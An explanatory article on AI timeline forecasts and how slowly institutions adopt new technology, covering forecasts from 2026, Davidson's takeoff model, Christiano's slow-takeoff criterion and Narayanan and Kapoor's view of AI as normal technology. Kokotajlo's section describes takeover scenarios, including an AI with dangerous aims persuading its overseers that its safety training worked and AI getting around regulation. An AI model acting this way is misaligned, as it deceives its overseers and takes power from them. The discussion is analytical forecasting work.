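# Short AI timelines and the slow pace of institutional change

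## What AI timelines forecast and how technologies spread

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters usually give it as probabilities spread over many years, though they sometimes use a single date as shorthand. By late 2026, some of the best-known forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would equal the best human experts in practically every field by 2030. Companies, professions, courts and governments have usually taken decades to absorb a major technology. Forecasters and their critics disagree about whether that slowness is a reason to doubt the early dates, partly because they are often forecasting different things.

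### What a timeline measures

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article that already counted the leading models as AGI. Ord would require somewhat more, but grants that this is debatable.

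Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some authors define it by what a system can do, others by what it has already done. Ord's loose definition draws on both. It requires AI to be powerful enough to take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and to be doubling the pace of science and technology. A system could have the power to take over before anyone outside its data centre noticed, but doubling the pace of science presumably requires laboratories and funders to use it.

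The capability date is when an AI system able to do the work first exists, and the impact date is when the effect on the economy or society is visible. Diffusion happens between the two dates. It is the spread of a technology through firms, professions, governments and households, including the changes they make in order to use it. The time between the dates is the diffusion lag. If a model able to do a tax accountant's whole job appeared in 2029, and employment in tax accountancy visibly began to fall in 2036, the diffusion lag would be seven years.

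### Why forecasters give a spread of years

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and loses control of the result. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast, from earlier in 2026, of when AI will equal top human experts on virtually every cognitive task. The forecast is spread over decades, although many readers took the scenario's title for a prediction. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

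Distributions like this are skewed because the event cannot happen earlier than now, but unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades. A single date leaves out this spread. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's curve put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning badly. A policy maker who hears "four years" will also take it to mean three to five, and complain if the event hasn't happened by then.

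Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be wide, partly because well-informed people disagree so much and partly because most of them are individually unsure as well. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. Given such a distribution, one person can truthfully warn that the world may change beyond recognition within a few years, and another can truthfully reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Some public disputes about timelines are probably just people emphasizing different parts of similar distributions. Hardly any outcome would prove a forecast that covers a century wrong, so it helps to track how forecasters revise their distributions when evidence comes in.

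Short timelines are forecasts that give AGI a large chance of arriving within the next few years, or up to about a decade. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a short timeline meant roughly ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty. Now many sceptics expect it in ten to twenty years. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

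### Forecasts in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human research team without any AI. The group's members put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

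Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their models had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. That is a good reason to change a forecast, but it is less clear by how much, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from a factor of 1.3 to 3, and Lifland's group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors.

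Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change his view.

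Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median of 2040. But he and Kokotajlo disagree less than their medians suggest. Patel (2026) brought the two together at the end of November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They discussed whether, before 2029, AI research would accelerate itself so sharply that it produced AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought that either probability called for a serious plan.

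Larger panels give later dates. The researchers behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, in April and May. They asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and defined AGI as a system on commercial sale that passes two tests:

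- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These years leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if AGI comes this century gives a rough estimate that a typical expert saw about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

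Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are about different events. A company can replace its own researchers without putting anything on sale or persuading a panel of experts that it has built AGI. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the panel answered months before METR's report. Superforecasters in particular have also recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

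### From invention to diffusion

Economists call a technology used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing, a general-purpose technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classify AI as one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide the process by which a discovery comes to have effects into four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen, and conclude that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Invention is the development of new methods that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into products people can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and norms change to fit it.

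The legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing in the online review journal Jotwell, gives a simple example. Invention happens when a company trains a new large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. Innovation happens when a software firm builds the model into a better tool for legal research. If one law firm then buys licences and a few of its lawyers try the tool, that is still only adoption.

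Suppose a memo on precedents used to take two junior lawyers a week, and with AI it takes one of them a day, mostly spent checking citations. The firm has to decide how many juniors to put on a case, what to charge clients who used to pay by the hour, and who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Partners may also wonder how juniors will learn the trade if they no longer do the research. Until many firms have settled questions like these, outsiders will see little change in the price of a lawsuit or the number of jobs for law graduates.

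Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the stages feed back into each other. Developers learn what to fix when people use a technology, so slow use can mean slow improvement. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay from Second Thoughts, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of training, playing only against itself. Waymo's driverless cars have been in development for some twenty years, because each version needs painstaking trials on real roads. AI timelines depend partly on how much of AI research resembles the chess program and how much resembles the cars.

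Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that institutions can intervene at many points in the long chain between a better model and its effects. They think some of the delay is good.

### Where the time goes

Staff have to learn which tasks a tool gets right, and much of what they know about their workplace is unwritten, so developers cannot simply train a model on it. Reorganisation takes longer, because a firm gains little from faster research until it changes the work that comes before and after. Procurement waits for annual budgets, tenders and security reviews. Safety testing has to happen where the tool will be used. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many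 false alarms. Regulation can keep the slowest step slow. The usual example, which *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also uses, is the clinical trial, which takes years however quickly AI finds the drug. The law can also prohibit a use altogether, as bans on AI legal advice do.

Each industry goes through these delays separately when it adopts a general-purpose technology, because lessons from one industry are often of little use in another. A hospital, for example, learns little about scheduling its own staff from how a bank reorganised its call centre.

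### Two speeds

Forecasters revise their AI timelines as new models and research results come out. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. By November, the same group expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

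The pace of institutional change depends on budgets, training courses, legislative sessions and habit. A ministry that began drafting a bill in response to the spring forecast might well still have been consulting on it when the November forecast came out, and a law degree takes longer than the time between the two.

People who hear a startling forecast tend to test it against the slower of these speeds, because many have watched an employer take three years to replace its payroll software and few can judge whether a 1.7-fold acceleration in AI research is plausible. History seems to support them. Second Thoughts recalls the grand claims made for the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, which all mattered a great deal but did not change everything at once. Ohm goes further and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the coming years will be unlike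 every earlier episode in the history of technology.

This is reasoning from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and it is only as reliable as those cases are similar to AI. No earlier technology could help install itself. AI that adapted itself to a job, so that the firm didn't have to reorganize the job around it, might spread much faster than computers did. Slow institutions also affect the impact date much more directly than the capability date. They delay the capability date only if developers need wide use, or the money and data that come with it, to build the next system.

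There are four positions on this problem. Kapoor and colleagues hold that institutions set the pace because people and organisations change more slowly than models improve. Forecasters who expect AI companies to automate their own research reply that a few fast adopters are enough, whatever the rest of the economy does. Others think slow adoption is a sign that models lack abilities. Patel (2026) still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive at work as a result. The fourth position is that adoption will lag by years, whereas earlier technologies took decades.

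## When a delay in adoption changes a forecast

Suppose most firms need ten years to make good use of a new kind of AI. A forecast of when AI will speed up economic growth should then be about ten years later than a forecast of when that AI will exist. A forecast of what the AI can do inside the company that built it hardly needs to change. Many published forecasts fall between these cases because the event they predict includes only part of the adoption process.

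### How much adoption the definitions include

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built an influential model of AI timelines, defines transformative AI as AI capable of accelerating economic growth as much as the industrial revolution did. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she puts world economic growth at roughly 0.1% a year before that revolution and 1% after it. Growth is now 2 to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring it to 20 or 30%. At 20%, the world economy would double in just under four years.

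Cotra's forecast is mostly about what AI systems will be able to do, although it is stated in terms of economic growth. She asks when systems will exist that would have this effect on growth if developers sold them in a free market and people used them wherever that was profitable. She allows that their owners may use them in other ways. If every government banned such a system on the day of its release, growth would stay at 3%, but the date she is forecasting would still have arrived.

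The phrase "wherever it paid" lets some of the friction back in. A bank that would have to rebuild its records before an AI could read them might correctly judge that adoption doesn't pay yet. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, deals with this by setting a limit on how much rebuilding is allowed. By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if two things are true:

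- Organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change the workflows so that the AI can perform the task in practice.
- They could make those changes within one year if they made this one of their priorities.

Davidson says AI could readily *automate* the task only if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion a day that are about as good. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020 and counts the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak.

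Because of the one-year limit, Davidson's milestone depends on how hard an AI is to integrate, but not on whether organisations are willing to try. If an insurer would need three years to reorganise its files before an AI could settle claims, the AI cannot yet readily do the job. If the insurer would need only eight months, the AI can readily do it, even if no insurer starts before 2035. Developers could therefore bring the milestone forward by making a model easier to install, without making it cleverer.

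Davidson mainly measures how many years pass between the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point where it could readily automate all of them. His simulation gives a median of about three years. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add around $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, but this assumes that firms deploy it wherever they could profitably do so within a year. He lists the model's omission of the lag between developing AI and deploying it as a limitation. He separately guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them, provided the AI does what people intend.

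In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff", and explains how either could be faster. If regulators lift restrictions one at a time over decades, a sudden jump in ability could have gradual effects. But if more advanced systems take less time to adopt, their effects could bunch together and arrive more suddenly than the abilities did. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and harder to forecast, since more things influence it.

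Toby Ord's threshold in the Forethought essay is looser. He gives three examples, any one of which might be enough. AI could have the power to take over, have doubled the pace of science, or have made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this threshold because people want their plans to take effect before it. He accepts that it is vague, pointing out that hikers can tell a mountain runs up into the clouds without knowing exactly where the cloud starts. The vagueness is acceptable if the examples would all come true at about the same time, but with a long diffusion lag they would not. AI might be able to take over in 2032 and put half the workforce out of work in 2050, and then Ord's median of 2038 would be a forecast of neither.

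Forecasting sites need stricter wording, because somebody has to decide when a question is settled. A long-running Metaculus question concerns the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and reach set scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming. Its developers also have to announce it publicly, but they don't have to sell it. Another Metaculus question depends on how fast the world economy doubles, so only actual production counts.

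### Slow takeoff and economic growth

The wording of that economic question comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at today's rate it takes about 24 years.

Writers disagree about what counts as a "slow" takeoff. The research group AI Impacts compares Christiano's criterion with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition, and most of it would be over before a legislature that takes five years to pass a law had acted.

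Davidson compared the criterion with estimates of past world output. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the one before it. Since 1913, each has taken more than half as long as the one before. A jump straight from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling would be steeper than anything in that record, although something comparable may have happened around the invention of agriculture. Davidson's best guess was that AI would cause a couple of jumps by a factor of three or four, and he put the chance of a jump by a factor of more than eight at over 20%.

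Slow institutions make Christiano's slow takeoff less likely. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. That requires firms to use fairly capable AI widely well before anyone builds the AI that doubles output in one year. If firms take ten years to adopt the weaker systems, the stronger ones may arrive in the meantime. The growth figures would then show almost no change before growth became explosive.

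Growth could look sudden even without an unusual delay in adoption. A short post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to affect the total, and by the time it shows up in world output, it may be close to transforming everything. A commenter on the post worked out how quickly the AI part would have to grow for this to happen. In the figures below, AI output triples every year and is simply added to human output, which stays fixed at 100.

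| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The total first doubles within one year between year 4 and year 5. It had very nearly doubled over the previous four years too, and a little ordinary growth in human output would have completed that doubling. So tripling AI output every year is about the borderline between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 150 to 300, after growth of only about half over the previous four years. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, however smoothly the AI had improved.

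The table tracks AI output, which depends on how good the systems are and how many people use them. If a profession resisted AI for years and then adopted it all at once, AI output could rise faster than the technology was improving. The sum also assumes that AI can replace people everywhere. In Davidson's growth model it can't, because production also needs physical inputs, such as bricks for a house. With machinery and technology held fixed, even unlimited mental labour would raise output only about fourfold.

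*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that if governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, very strong AI tools could exist for years without making everyone rich, and a test based on growth would miss them. The post suggests looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. This is sensible, but such measures would be specific to one trade, and they would not give forecasters a single date.

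### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) makes the fullest argument for keeping economic growth out of AI timelines. Some people had told him that transformative AI could not be less than five years away, because AI would already be adding to world growth if it were. Others reasoned that if he gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2032, he should give nearly an even chance to 8% growth by 2025. He thought economic growth was the wrong event for both groups to watch.

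Kokotajlo wants timelines to know how long people have to prevent a disaster. For this purpose, the date that matters is what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, or the day the system finishes training. More probably, it would be a period in which people gradually lost influence over what happened next.

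Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from progress in AI. Each would come some time after AI gained the necessary abilities. Expecting them to coincide means assuming that they require similar abilities and follow after similar delays. Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume either. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

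He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems before they become cheaper. To speed up the whole economy, AI must do many jobs for less than the workers cost, but a single AI that advised a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Growth also takes time, because firms have to design products, test them, build factories and win customers from established competitors. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

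An AI with dangerous aims might succeed without conquering anything, by persuading the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Plenty of respected people would probably be saying this already. In other scenarios, no AI has aims of its own. In one, rival superpowers keep their best systems off the market, so economic growth stays flat while the danger increases. In another, a company that dismisses the risks uses its AI to win the argument about them.

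In several of these scenarios, slow institutions widen the gap. Licensing rules that keep AI out of hospitals delay growth, but they have little effect on a system that is still in the laboratory. Kokotajlo later added a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which red tape prevents AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the red tape.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, though world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He thought it was already fairly clear by 1700 whose culture would dominate, and that other peoples could do little to change it.

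Christiano disputed the history, arguing that somebody watching the most advanced countries would have seen an acceleration well before 1850. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was already very fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth had roughly doubled too. Kokotajlo agreed that figures for the leading countries are better than world totals, and concluded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He still maintained that the decisive events had mostly happened by the time the acceleration was clear.

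Other objections concern AI itself. One is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so we should expect some growth before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo answered that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could well be able to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. The 30% is an illustration, and his answer depends on the order in which AI acquires its abilities, which is what the two sides disagree about.

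A second, stronger objection is that even if GDP lags, major commercial uses of AI should appear before the point of no return, so their absence is some evidence against a short timeline. Kokotajlo mostly accepted this and suggested the market value of leading AI projects as a better indicator than GDP. Market value should respond sooner because investors pay for expected profits, even before customers such as hospitals have finished procurement.

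Kokotajlo later reviewed *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, stood by its argument, and reported that he had not persuaded Christiano. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy a system and benefit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. If Christiano is right, the diffusion lag is short and growth figures can serve as a warning.

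Kokotajlo's argument is strong as a warning against treating flat growth as proof that nothing is coming, but weaker as a forecast. A long list of ways disaster could come first does not show how probable any of them is, and he concedes that the point of no return might come years after growth takes off. His reasoning also depends on his purpose. A finance ministry that wants to know when income tax receipts will fall doesn't need to know when the point of no return will come, and its forecast depends mostly on how long adoption is delayed.

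### Tasks and occupations in the researcher surveys

Surveys of AI researchers appear to measure the lag directly. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had published at the leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. For that, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

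The researchers told both groups to think about feasibility and not adoption, so the 69 years between the two answers should not include the time society would need to adopt the machines. Taken literally, the answers nearly contradict each other, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time.

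The wording may explain part of the gap. People asked about full automation had first answered questions about particular occupations, and picturing a surgeon or a shop assistant at work may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction not to, since it is hard to imagine the end of all jobs without wondering whether it would be allowed.

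Grace and colleagues also found that, within each question, researchers gave later dates when asked how probable the event was by a certain year than when asked in which year it would reach a certain probability. Because wording affects the answers this much, neither 2047 nor 2116 is strong evidence alone, and the difference between them is a poor estimate of the diffusion lag. Both figures are also old for this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more recent, but its median of 2050 is for AGI on commercial sale, assuming it arrives this century, so it cannot simply replace either figure.

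### Adding the lag to a forecast

Slow adoption by institutions can affect a forecast in three ways. It can add time between the capability date and the impact date. It can be evidence about what AI can do now, if firms are holding back because the systems don't work well enough. It can also delay the progress of AI itself, if developers depend on customers for money or data.

Simple arithmetic can be used to work out only how much time a delay adds. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI able to do most office work will arrive in 2028, a 40% chance for 2032 and a 30% chance for 2040. The lag before it visibly changes employment is equally likely to be two years or ten, regardless of when the AI arrives, so there are six possible outcomes.

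| Capability date | Lag | Impact date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 2030 | 15% |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 15% |
| 2032 | 2 years | 2034 | 20% |
| 2032 | 10 years | 2042 | 20% |
| 2040 | 2 years | 2042 | 15% |
| 2040 | 10 years | 2050 | 15% |

The chance that the AI exists by 2035 is 70%, but the chance of a visible effect on employment by then is only 35%, because only two of the six rows end by 2035 (in 2030 and 2034). If one forecaster published the first figure and another the second, readers would think they disagreed, even though both figures come from the same forecast.

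The calculation assumed that the lag is independent of the capability date, which is probably false. If AI arrives as early as 2028, that might be because it has sped up its own development, in which case much better versions would soon follow and might be easier to install. If the 2028 case always has the short lag, the chance of impact by 2035 rises to 50%. On the other hand, firms and regulators would be unprepared for AI in 2028, whereas by 2040 they would have had years of practice with weaker systems. If the 2028 case always has the long lag, the chance falls to 20%.

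Part of that swing occurs because the changes also make short lags more or less common overall. Suppose short and long lags stay equally likely overall, and the 2032 and 2040 cases share the remaining short and long lags. The chance of impact by 2035 is then about 41% if early AI spreads quickly and 29% if it spreads slowly. That difference is still sizeable, and readers can't calculate it from a forecast that gives one distribution for capability and a separate average for the lag.

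The other two effects of slow institutions would change the first column of the table. A forecaster who took low use as a sign of low ability would move probability from 2028 towards 2040, and one who thought that AI research needs paying customers would push back the dates themselves. A forecaster can easily count the same slowness twice. Suppose the forecaster sees that few law firms rely on AI, cuts the chance of a 2028 arrival from 30% to 10%, moves the difference to 2040 and then adds the lag as before. The chance of impact by 2035 drops from 35% to 25%. If the law firms were only waiting for their insurers to approve the software, the cut was a mistake, because the ten-year lag already included that wait.

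## The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they expect this to take decades, most of them after AI has the necessary capabilities. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

### Four speed limits

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference match each stage of the process with something that slows it and a way to measure progress.

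| Stage | What slows it | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Models are less reliable than they are capable | Trials of how much a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys of users |
| Organisations and law | Firms, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

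The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but more research does not always mean faster progress. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that published more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and then one kind, the transformer, dominated the field for most of a decade. This limit now looks the weakest of the four, given METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast methods improve.

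At the product stage, they accept that each advance in method reduces the work of building an application. Language models have made a translation app almost trivial to write. But the machine-learning systems that choose what people see on social media still need something like a million lines of other code. Benchmarks tend to hide this remaining work. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which mostly tests the recall of legal knowledge. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and it is hard to test because good lawyers disagree about which filing is best. Automating that work would change the profession far more than passing the exam did.

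Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about forecasting questions. Metaculus has one on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. At the time they wrote, forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence about whether AI will replace professional workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to a tool and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included software that types up dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

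The first example also shows how quickly a limit can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it made the software switch to a thinking model automatically when needed, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. The doctors are a harder case, because a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient and be sued for it.

Organisations and laws change most slowly. Factory owners waited nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station for large gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, though the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it up. Earlier software has already made the easy parts of office work faster, and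 what remains slow is often slow because of a regulation or some other outside constraint. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has twice as much to read.

People who think institutions set the pace also expect gradual effects because when a task is automated, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, some of which didn't exist before. If AGI is defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task, the set of tasks it must be able to do therefore keeps changing. The effects would also reach different industries at different times.

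### Old statistics and a sepsis alarm

Much of the evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious comes from a 2023 review led by Angelina Wang, with Narayanan and Kapoor among the co-authors. The reviewers collected about fifty applications in which an organisation makes decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do. Courts use such predictions to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and child protection agencies use them to decide which families to investigate. Most of the applications used decades-old statistical techniques, typically regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex machine learning was rare, and the reviewers found no transformers.

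Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in this kind of work, use lags decades behind invention. The review supports that conclusion only if newer methods would do the job better. Whether a particular defendant will reoffend depends largely on events that nobody can foresee, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the error in predicting human affairs is unavoidable. A court that keeps its regression model because a transformer would predict no better isn't being slow to adopt new methods. The review also covers decisions about individuals, where officials often have to give reasons, so it is a poor guide to how fast a marketing department or a software firm will change its tools.

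Epic's sepsis tool is their example of why caution makes sense. The tool was meant to warn doctors early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on patients at their own hospital and found that it missed two thirds of cases. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, it caught 7% of the sepsis patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had used a different definition of sepsis.

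Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the model's variables, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The model did well in Epic's own tests partly because this variable indicated that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports that explanation. It found that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests.

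This is good evidence that success in the laboratory can mislead. It is weaker evidence that safety slows adoption, because US hospitals had already widely adopted the tool when later evaluations found it much less accurate, as Scientific American reports. Epic sold it as part of patient-record software that many hospitals already used, so they could switch it on without buying a new system. An institution's existing supplier can apparently spread a new product quickly, even a bad one. However, the tool only raised an alarm, and doctors still decided what to do. Handing over that decision is the step Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest.

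### Why a breakthrough should not matter

Interest in the normal technology thesis surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never predicted that models would stop improving. In their view, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough announced the next day would be evidence for or against their thesis. They saw GPT-5 as a sign that AI companies were turning to the slow work of making products. By then, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and working directly with farmers, to fit its models to their needs.

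They apply the same reasoning to the near future. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what they expected 2027 to look like, they replied "pretty much like the world in 2025". Two years is enough to train several new models, but hardly enough for a hospital to reorganise its wards or a legislature to rewrite its liability law. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think political choices could still lead to very different futures.

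They go too far in saying that no breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They accept that better methods have already reduced the work of building some products. A model that could learn a firm's unwritten habits by watching its staff for a week would shorten the later stages too, and a forecaster who heard about one should predict an earlier impact date. Higher scores on a mathematics exam would be a much weaker reason to do so.

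Narayanan and Kapoor give recursive self-improvement little space in their essay for the same reason. Suppose an AI redesigned itself over a weekend and became far more intelligent. It would still lack the records that a hospital is forbidden to share and the results of experiments that nobody had run, and it would still need somebody's permission to act. They argue that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had mostly talked past them.

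However, a sufficiently clever system might find ways around outside limits, for example by predicting an experiment's result well enough to make the experiment unnecessary, or by talking a regulator into granting permission. The argument therefore depends heavily on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, elsewhere in the essay, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at such tasks, unlike at chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. If they are wrong about persuasion, the need for permission is a much weaker barrier. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

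Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also excludes military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That is a large gap for a forecaster who, like Kokotajlo, worries mainly about who or what might seize power. An army can pay for a system that no hospital could afford, and it doesn't have to wait for customers.

### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Their central claim is still that institutions set the pace. They also still want society to prepare for many kinds of harm, with AI alignment as only one of several defences. None of the four theses that summarise their worldview gives a number of years.

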